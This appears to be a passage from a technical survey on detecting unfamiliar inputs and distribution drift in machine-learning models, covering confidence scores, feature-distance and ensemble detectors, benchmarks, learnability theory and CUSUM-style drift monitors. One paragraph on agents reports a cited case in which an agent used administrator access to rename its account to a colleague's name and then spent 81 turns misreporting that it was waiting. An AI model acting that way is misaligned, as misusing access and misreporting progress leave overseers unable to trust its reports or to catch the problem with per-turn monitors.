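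Underspecification explains the differences between the copies, but it doesn't explain why they all did badly. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, and choosing the best copy would have recovered perhaps five of them. Selecting a better model from the same training procedure can therefore help only a little with these images, but it can matter much more for other kinds of behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of a language model to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how much more readily each version linked a pronoun to a given occupation when the pronoun was "she" rather than "he", and how closely that difference followed the actual share of women in the occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, even though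 their scores were nearly the same.

### Confidence far from the data

A model that fails on an unfamiliar input would do less harm if it were unsure of its answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident when the input is far enough from the training data.

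These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero if it is negative. As long as no unit switches between the two states, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for a class is

score = v · x + a,

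where x is the input and v and a are fixed for that class and region. A straight line leading away from the training data crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in one region for ever. From there on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the steepest slope pulls steadily ahead of the others.

The network turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total of the exponentials. With two classes, a lead of L gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). If the lead grows by 0.5 for every unit of distance, the probability is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even though the input has not become more typical of the class. The probability continues towards 100% as distance increases unless the scores of two or more classes tie exactly for the steepest slope.

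The theorem concerns inputs at unlimited distance, but real inputs are often bounded. A pixel can't be brighter than white, so a network can't reach arbitrarily high confidence on images, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. Hein and colleagues also found a partial remedy for bounded inputs, which was to train networks to be unsure far from the data. Ordinary samples could never cover everything outside the training data, so the procedure searched near each sample for the inputs on which the network was most confident. Confidence far from the data fell considerably, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

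Confidence can also become unreliable close to the training data. D'Amour and colleagues compared the calibration of networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Two networks that differed only in the seed for the last stage of training had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth. A detector that relies on confidence scores is subject to both problems.

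### Familiar and unfamiliar accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models' accuracy on unfamiliar data often rises in line with their accuracy on familiar data. A model that follows this trend can still be much less accurate on the unfamiliar data, but a developer who picks the model with the higher test score will often get the better one for both.

The pneumonia experiment is an exception, because the higher score came from a feature that was useless elsewhere. The trend is also little help in choosing between models with nearly equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data and tested them on British patients, who resembled the training group, and on non-British patients. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. This is compatible with a strong trend across models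 of very different quality, because when test scores differ by a fraction of a point, other differences between the models can easily matter more.

Broader training data might help, since fewer inputs would be unfamiliar. An early comparison by D'Amour and colleagues supports this. Alongside ResNet-50, they tested a larger network called BiT, which its developers had trained on the JFT-300M collection and then adjusted on ImageNet. In the table, ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The altered images are ImageNet photographs with each distortion at its strongest available level.

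| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

BiT gained about 10 points on ordinary images and 36 on pixelated ones, so the loss from pixelation fell from 56 points to 31. The loss from changes in brightness fell only from 15 points to 14. BiT had both more data and a larger network, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Copies of BiT still differed from one another, and on images with changed contrast they differed more than copies of ResNet-50 did.

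Developers have since trained much larger models on much more data, and the losses in the table don't show how much such models would lose today. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that collecting more data does not remove shortcuts, because large collections contain systematic biases too. BiT's results are compatible with that view, since the gap narrowed but did not close. Repeating the old tests on a newer model would not settle the question. If its training data included the test photographs or close copies of them, a high score would not be evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar images.

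### Language models and agents

Language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, make this difficulty much worse. Developers train the largest on much of the public web, so almost everything a user types has familiar topics and vocabulary, though the exact wording of almost every long request is new. Whether an input counts as out of distribution therefore depends on which of its features one compares with the training data, and people who can't see that data can't make the comparison.

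It is also unclear which data should count as a language model's training data. Developers typically train a model first on a large general collection of text and then on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, and a request can resemble the first set but not the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the random seeds used in both stages affected how much their pronoun models relied on gender.

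It is more practical to ask whether the task is new to the model. Familiar words can pose an unfamiliar task, and a model may handle the usual version through a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues mention a language model that seemed to reason, but its accuracy fell to chance once researchers removed superficial correlations from the test questions. Developers can look for such shortcuts without knowing the training data. They specify how the model should behave and test it, for instance by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. These tests cover only the changes that somebody has thought of.

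Long tasks are another source of unfamiliar situations. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Hodge and colleagues argue that detection has to account for interactions between agents and changes in their surroundings as well as the distribution of the data. An agent's own actions help determine what it meets next, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that its developers never tested. Even without this effect, small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

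In practice the steps are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A monitor that judged each of those turns separately might have found nothing odd.

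Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. In the median run, the original error came 18% of the way through and the visible failure came much later, so the step at which a run visibly fails is often a poor place to look for the cause. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information before the failure that contradicted the mistaken belief, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate, because a language model labelled the runs and reported high confidence for only 38 of them. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents make similar early mistakes and recover, and it doesn't establish that the agents failed because their situations were unfamiliar.

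Finally, the model itself can change while the inputs stay the same. Many organisations use a language model that another company runs and can update without telling them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), an independent researcher's classification of failures, lists these silent updates under "model drift", although in this case the distribution of the outputs shifts. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't cover this situation, because it compares one classifier's performance in two settings. After an update, even the source error is unknown until somebody measures it again.

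Replacing a model with an updated version can change many of its answers even if the test score stays the same. The copies of ResNet-50 had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but any two of them gave different answers to an average of 16% of those photographs and 51% of the unfamiliar photographs in ObjectNet.

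## Detecting single unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that checks one input at a time has no correct answer to compare with the model's output, so it has to use the input itself or what happens inside the model. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score each input by how familiar it looks and flag any that score below a threshold.

### Thresholds and measures of accuracy

To set a threshold, an engineer can score familiar cases held back from training. With 1,000 such cases, a threshold just above the 50th lowest score flags 5% of them. The false alarm rate in use will also be about 5%, provided that the familiar cases met there resemble those in the sample. The miss rate still depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up.

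Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Another common measure, the false positive rate at 95% detection or FPR@95, describes a detector's performance at a single threshold. Some researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and report the share of familiar inputs it flags. Others set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second convention, in which a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the detector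 missed.

Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector attached to the invented classifier flags 80% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones. Its FPR@95 under Li and colleagues' convention is 20%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Each day it would flag 80 of the 100 unfamiliar cases and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 14% of its 575 flags would be for unfamiliar cases. A stricter threshold that flagged 1% of familiar cases would cut the false alarms to 99, but with the same bell curves it would catch only 56 unfamiliar cases.

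### Confidence scores

The simplest detector flags an input if the classifier gives too low a probability to its chosen answer. This probability is called the maximum softmax probability.

The network calculates this probability from its scores for the classes, known as logits, and only the differences between them matter. Logits of 9 and 4 give the leading class 99.3%, and so do logits of 5 and 0. The energy score also uses their overall level:

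T × log Σ exp(f_c / T),

where f_c is the logit for class c, the sum runs over all classes and T is a constant called the temperature. With T at 1, the two inputs score 9.007 and 5.007, so a threshold between these values would separate them. This helps if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. It doesn't deal with inputs very far from the training data, where the leading logit of a ReLU network can keep growing with distance and the energy score grows with it.

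Both scores fail when a network is confident about a kind of input that was not in its training data. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, with much the same confidence as for real trucks. Telling cars from trucks does not require learning what distinguishes either from a dog.

Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet contain several objects, so more than one label may be right, and networks trained on ImageNet classify them with lower confidence. When Li and colleagues tested how well scores based on logits separated such photographs from pictures of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

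### Distance in feature space

Just before the last layer, a network represents each input as a list of numbers called features. A Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. The engineer calculates the average feature vector μ_c for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary and move together within classes. The score of an input with feature vector z is

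−min over c of (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ.

If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each difference from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. A difference of 3 adds 9 to the total if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 if it is 10. The detector flags the input if even the nearest class is too far away.

The Mahalanobis detector can't use differences that the network has discarded. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of new examples correctly. When they then tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the detector's AUROC was 0.537, little better than guessing.

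Irrelevant differences can also obscure useful ones. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative combinations of features in four networks trained on ImageNet. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them in advance without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will appear.

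### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often copies of one network that differ only in their random seeds. The copies should agree on an input if the training data determine the right answer, but may disagree otherwise.

A standard way to measure disagreement uses entropy, which is zero when a prediction gives one answer a probability of 100% and 1 bit when it splits evenly between two answers. Disagreement is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose four copies each give "cat" and "dog" 50%. The average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement is zero. If two copies instead give "cat" 100% and the other two give "dog" 100%, the average prediction is the same, but each individual prediction has zero entropy, so disagreement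 is 1 bit. Ensembles can therefore distinguish an ambiguous picture from one on which the training data give no guidance.

Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies described earlier disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet photographs and on 16% of ordinary ones. A detector that flagged every disagreement between two copies would therefore miss about half of the unfamiliar photographs and raise many false alarms.

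Li and colleagues also object in principle that, as familiar data accumulate, the range of models that fit them narrows, so disagreement tends to disappear even on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this by estimating the uncertainty in the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single model. Whole networks may need much more data before disagreement disappears, since the ResNet-50 copies still disagreed after training on all of ImageNet. Computation is another obstacle, because an ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times as much as one network. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles, and approximations that need less computation, insufficient for most safety-critical uses while a system is running.

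### Generative likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of its training inputs without needing labels, and many such models can estimate the probability density p(x) of a new input x. An OOD detector can flag inputs with low density, but this method can miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Eric Nalisnick and co-workers, in which generative models assigned higher densities to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on.

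This can happen even if the model is accurate. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 numbers drawn independently from a standard bell curve. The input with the highest density is all zeros, and its density is roughly e^500 times that of a typical draw. Yet typical draws lie about √1,000, or 32, units from that point, and inputs close to it practically never occur. A detector that relied on density would accept such an input as extremely familiar.

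One remedy is to check whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Here, the input's distance from zero would show that it is atypical. But an engineer who checked the average of the 1,000 numbers would find nothing unusual, since typical draws also average close to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of which property to check is subjective.

Improving a generative model can make it a worse detector. In another example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs is centred on 0 and gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar inputs very badly but raises its AUROC to 0.92. This is because likelihood then falls steadily from left to right across the data, and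 unfamiliar inputs tend to lie to the right of familiar ones.

Real models can learn the wrong level of detail. Normalising flows, a type of generative model, tend to learn how neighbouring pixels vary together rather than what an image depicts. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They trained the model on ImageNet and scored each image by how well the model could remove noise from it. This worked reasonably well for detecting photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist as unfamiliar, but failed badly on close-ups of textures, because the model could often reconstruct them accurately despite never training on them.

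### Benchmark results

In July 2025, Li and colleagues published results for 14 image classifiers with ImageNet as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of categories outside the standard ImageNet collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, random flagging would also accept 95% of unfamiliar ones. Maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the prediction each accepted more than 60%.

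The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that four of the classifiers accepted, so lower figures are better. The last, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, is a very large network first trained on images from across the internet.

| Classifier | ImageNet-OOD: softmax | ImageNet-OOD: largest logit | Textures: softmax | Textures: largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
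| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Neither score is always better. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five methods in which none was always best, although maximum softmax probability was best overall. At its average rate in Li and colleagues' tests, a detector on the invented classifier would catch about 34 of the 100 unfamiliar cases each day and raise 495 false alarms, so only 6% of the cases it flagged would be unfamiliar.

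Larger models and more varied training data help, but part of the gain may come from making the test images more familiar. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger collection called ImageNet-21K. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC jumped for those first trained on that larger collection, while their ordinary accuracy changed little. Scale also did not remove the overlap in features between familiar and unfamiliar images. Even a linear classifier trained on both familiar images and ImageNet-OOD, using the largest network's features, had an AUROC below 0.95.

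The results for text were worse. The language model BART was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Li and colleagues tested it on sentences from image captions, and each of the four scores flagged at most 5% of them, no better than flagging at random. But the task was the same as in training, so BART may have classified many of them correctly.

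### Flags and wrong answers

An unfamiliar case matters mainly because the model may get it wrong, so a detector needs to flag the cases the model gets wrong. The table shows the hypothetical detector's daily results if, within each group, it is equally likely to flag the model's errors and its correct answers.

| | Cases | Flags | Errors | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 | 396 | 20 |
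| Unfamiliar | 100 | 80 | 40 | 32 |
| All | 10,000 | 575 | 436 | 52 |

The detector stops 12% of the errors and lets the other 384 through. Flagging 575 cases at random would stop about 25, roughly half as many as the detector.

The number of errors stopped depends heavily on the assumption that flags are unrelated to errors. If the familiar cases the detector flags are unusually hard, with an error rate of 20% instead of 4%, it stops 131 errors. With the same 80% and 5%, it could stop as few as 20 errors or all 436. No measure of how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar cases can distinguish between these outcomes.

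Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they stop. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. They point out that this task is easy enough to measure that researchers don't need a substitute. Benchmark images of known categories come with correct labels, and any answer is wrong for an image from a category the model can't name, so researchers can count the errors a monitor stops.

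Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of data and network, and found that the ranking depended on the measure. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training examples and rejects any input that falls outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it showed no such advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. They also found that leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejected images that were errors stayed at 68%. This small gain follows directly from aiming to catch errors rather than unfamiliar images, since a monitor built for that purpose should not treat misclassified images as normal.

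### Unfamiliar inputs and safety assurance

Safety engineers have a reason to detect unfamiliar inputs even if the model might be right about them. Before deployment, they assemble a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues stress that its claims hold only within the declared operating domain. Outside that domain, a correct answer may be luck, and the engineers have no evidence about how often the system will be right.

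The invented classifier's developers can measure its 4% error rate on familiar cases and design the rest of the system to tolerate about 396 errors a day. They would not normally know its 40% error rate on unfamiliar cases, which could be as high as 100%. Unfamiliar cases could therefore cause up to 100 errors a day without a detector, but at most 20 with one that flags 80% of them. This limit is useful even though the detector stops only 12% of all errors. However, it depends on the 80% figure, which the developers can measure only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought to collect.

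Hodge and colleagues recommend stating requirements for detectors as numbers, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also warn that some of the literature wrongly treats "unfamiliar" as a synonym for "unsafe".

Engineers can connect the two ideas by testing how the model behaves as conditions change. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault system that inspects photographs of welds. The team altered the brightness of test images, found the range outside which the classifier's performance dropped sharply, and set the monitor to raise an alarm outside that range. They did the same for blur. A French testing laboratory then evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of alteration, it caught 90% to 100% of the images with medium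 or strong alterations, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. In a factory where bad photographs were rarer than in the test, a larger share of the alarms would be false. The laboratory counted altered images, not misclassified welds, so the results don't show how many wrong answers the monitor would stop.

Tests of error detection are limited in a similar way. Developers can count the errors a monitor stops on a labelled test set, but it may do worse on kinds of error missing from that set. Correct answers are usually unavailable while the system is running, so even a monitor designed to catch errors has to rely on indirect signs, such as the system's confidence or the input's distance from the training data.

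### The argument that standard scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues accept that out-of-distribution detection can be worthwhile but argue that the standard scores are unsuited to it. A classifier's confidence reflects uncertainty about which known label fits, and feature distance reflects how unusual the network's internal representation of an input is. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input is among unfamiliar inputs compared with familiar ones, and familiar data can only be used to estimate how likely it is among familiar ones.

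One approach is to train a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. Detection improved for most collections of new categories, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the categories the network was supposed to recognise.

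A detector can sometimes use descriptions of unfamiliar categories instead of examples, although someone still has to think of those categories. Hodge and colleagues report that when researchers gave CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, only the names of the unfamiliar categories, it detected images from closely related categories with over 90% accuracy.

Li and colleagues and Guérin and colleagues both criticise standard practice, but they disagree about what a detector should flag. Li and colleagues count a flag on a photograph with several objects as a mistake, because such a photograph is familiar. Guérin and colleagues would count the same flag as a success if the classifier picked the wrong label, which it may well do. Confusing doubt about the label with unfamiliarity is therefore a serious fault in a monitor meant to enforce an operating domain, but it can be an advantage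 in one meant to stop wrong answers.

A team that needs both functions could use separate monitors and measure each against its own aim, but this would produce more false alarms. For mild changes, such as noisy images or scans from a different hospital, Li and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a model that can handle the change over a monitor that only flags it.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

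Better scores might still solve the problem given enough training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether any algorithm could do this. They define a class of classifiers, each of which either assigns an input to a known category or flags it as unfamiliar. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm trained only on familiar examples approaches the lowest error possible in that class as the number of examples grows. The gap between the algorithm's error and that minimum must stay within a single bound that shrinks towards zero and holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

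Fang and colleagues' central negative result concerns overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one kind of input makes up 20% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and a share α of all cases is unfamiliar. Accepting inputs of this kind produces errors in 0.5α of all cases, while flagging them produces errors in 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better if α is below 2/7, or about 29%, and flagging is better above that. An algorithm that trains only on familiar cases can't determine which is better, because its data doesn't depend on α or on how common this kind of input is among unfamiliar cases. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable when such an overlap exists, α could take any value, and the available classifiers include both one that makes no errors on familiar cases and one that flags every unfamiliar case.

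Detection is not always learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If the unfamiliar inputs can lie anywhere the familiar ones don't, detection with ordinary neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images formally meet the first condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so a guarantee that holds as data grow without limit may have little practical value.

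Detection is more promising if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues show that, for bounded inputs and a learnable classification task, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds as data accumulate. Eventually almost every familiar input has training examples closer than this minimum distance, while no unfamiliar input does. Photographs that differ from the training data in both subject and style fit this condition. It is still unknown whether a detector can reliably learn to spot closely related categories, such as dogs for a network trained on cats. An adversary can also choose inputs that defeat both the model and the detector, and Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues note in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that the reported accuracy of many detectors for such attacks is disputed.

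Fang and colleagues infer that engineers need different algorithms for different settings. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) later adapted the theory to the measures researchers commonly use and again found both impossible cases and practical settings where the obstacles may not arise. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability, which broadly means that the amount of data needed may vary from problem to problem, with no single amount that is enough for all of them. An engineer may then know that enough data would produce a good detector without knowing how much the task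 requires.

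## Detecting drift across many inputs

A score that barely separates individual familiar and unfamiliar inputs can still reveal a change across many inputs. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.77, the centres of the curves are only about one standard deviation apart, so a single score is weak evidence. But averaging 16 independent scores cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, so the expected averages for the two groups are about four of these smaller standard deviations apart.

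Some drift monitors compare a sample of the model's answers with correct ones and track the error rate. This measures any loss of accuracy directly, but correct answers are often scarce and arrive late. Other monitors track the inputs or the model's outputs. They can use every case as soon as it arrives, but a change in either doesn't necessarily mean the model is making more errors.

### Monitors that need correct answers

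If unfamiliar cases rise from 1% to 3% of the invented classifier's cases, its error rate rises from 4.36% to 5.08%, which adds 72 errors a day. People who check 200 randomly chosen answers a day would find an average of 8.72 errors before the change, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.0436 × 0.9564) = 2.89, and 10.16 after it. The increase of 1.44 is half a standard deviation, which nobody would notice on a single day.

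Over n days the expected excess adds up to 1.44n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only as 2.89√n. The excess reaches three standard deviations when

1.44n = 3 × 2.89√n,

which gives n ≈ 36 days. By then the classifier has made about 2,600 extra errors.

This calculation assumes that the checkers know when to start counting. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, removes that assumption. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It updates a running total each day:

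S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

Here x_t is the number of errors found on day t, and k is usually about halfway between the normal daily count and the count the engineer wants to detect, which makes it 9.44 in this example. A day with 12 errors adds 2.56 to the total and a day with 7 subtracts 2.44, but the total never goes below zero. Before the drift, the total tends to fall by 0.72 a day, so it stays fairly low. Afterwards it tends to rise by 0.72 a day, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h.

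Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table gives approximate averages for the invented classifier, assuming the total is zero when the drift begins.

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.5 months | 13 days |
| 24 | 2 years | 29 days |
| 36 | 15 years | 46 days |

Raising the threshold by 12 delays detection by about 16 days but cuts the rate of false alarms to about an eighth. A team that can investigate alarms with little effort would probably choose the lowest of the three thresholds.

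CUSUM requires the engineer to know the normal error rate. The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, estimates it from the stream. If p is the error rate over the first i checked answers, its standard deviation is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). The method stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and raises an alarm at p_min + 3s_min.

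Because p is an average over the whole record, a long stable period slows detection. After a year at 4.36%, with counts that match their expected values, a rise to 5.08% would trigger a warning in about 45 days and an alarm in about 103. A short record can be worse, because after only 30 days at 4.36% the alarm line is at 5.15%, above the new error rate, and an alarm would come only by chance.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, discards old results instead. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and considers every way of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than ε, it drops the older part. In its basic form,

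ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The two parts of the window contain n₀ and n₁ results, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the engineer doesn't have to choose its length.

The formula allows for any normal error rate and any date of change, which makes it very conservative when errors are rare. With δ at 5%, a difference of 0.72 percentage points counts as drift only if each part holds more than 170,000 answers, which is over two years of checks. A refinement that uses the variance of the results would detect the drift about eight months after it began, if a stable year had preceded it. CUSUM is faster because the engineer sets the normal error rate and the size of change to detect in advance.

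The shortage of correct answers causes much of the delay in all three methods. If people checked all 10,000 answers, the excess would be 3.5 standard deviations on the first day. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) criticises error-rate monitors because they have to wait for errors to accumulate and don't show where in a system the drift began.

Correct answers can also arrive late. Leest and colleagues used a model to predict which music subscribers would leave. It scores each subscription a week before expiry, and a customer counts as lost after 30 days without renewing, so the correct answer is available only 37 days after the prediction. With the same delay, the checkers of the invented classifier would have to wait until day 73 for their 36 days of evidence, and by then it would have made about 5,300 extra errors.

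### Monitors that need only inputs or outputs

The hypothetical detector from the previous section, which flags 80% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones, would reveal the same drift much sooner. Its flag rate would rise from 5.75% to 7.25%, or from 575 to 725 flags a day. The standard deviation of the daily count is about 23, so the rise would exceed six standard deviations on the first day. Much of this advantage comes from seeing all 10,000 cases. But the flag rate is also more sensitive than the error rate to the share of unfamiliar cases, so even with 200 cases a day, the excess would reach three standard deviations in 11 days instead of 36.

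A more general method is the two-sample test, which compares a recent batch of data with a reference batch and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. For a single numerical feature, such as a customer's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of each batch at or below every possible value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 10,000 cases in each batch, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, but with a million in each, 0.19 points is enough. A large system can therefore flag statistically significant changes that are too small to matter.

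Images and text contain too many variables for a KS test on each to work well. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of condensing the data first. They used several datasets and kinds of shift, and varied how strong each shift was and how much of the data it affected. Two-sample tests worked best when a pre-trained classifier had reduced each input to a shorter list of numbers. Classifiers trained to tell old data from new also tended to help in describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful. One NeurIPS reviewer (2019) welcomed the paper's distinction between harmless and harmful shifts but found it underdeveloped.

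In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared the accuracy and speed of detectors from three free software libraries. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One classifier, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% accuracy on one of the new collections. On that shift, detectors that judged one photograph at a time took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds each, but their AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.77.

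Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs generally detected the shift better, and larger windows helped. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 photographs. A method based on the Hellinger distance between distributions rarely detected the shift in small windows. The same KS test ran faster in one software library than in another.

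These timings cover only computation. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window. The main results also give no false alarm rate for the window tests, which matters because a test that always raised an alarm would have a perfect detection rate. Finally, every photograph in a shifted window came from the new collection. After the invented classifier's drift, a window of 64 cases would contain only about two unfamiliar ones, a shift that is much harder to detect.

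### Many features and moving baselines

The more features a monitor tests, the more false alarms it will raise by chance. If it tests 300 stable features a day at the 5% level, it will raise about 15 false alarms daily. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a day, which still allows about 18 a year. Limiting them to one a year requires a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations for each test. The invented classifier's flag count would still exceed that threshold on the first day, but a change that takes 36 days to reach three standard deviations would take nearly 80 days to reach 4.4.

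The problem also arises with short lists of tests. In a demonstration on the music service, Leest and colleagues tested for five possible pipeline faults each week for 12 weeks and flagged any change significant at the 10% level. With 60 tests, up to about six flags would be unsurprising even if the pipeline worked perfectly.

Engineers can instead average the changes in all the features and test the average once. This works well when every feature changes slightly, but it is poor at detecting a large change in one feature. If the KS gap for one feature out of 300 rises by 0.3 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.001.

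A monitor that keeps updating its reference batch can miss slow drift. Suppose the unfamiliar share rises from 1% to 3% over 200 days instead of overnight, so that the expected daily number of flags rises by 0.75 each day. If the monitor compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days, the excess is about 12 flags, or half a standard deviation, and it grows no further because the baseline rises too. With a fixed baseline, the excess reaches three standard deviations after about 93 days.

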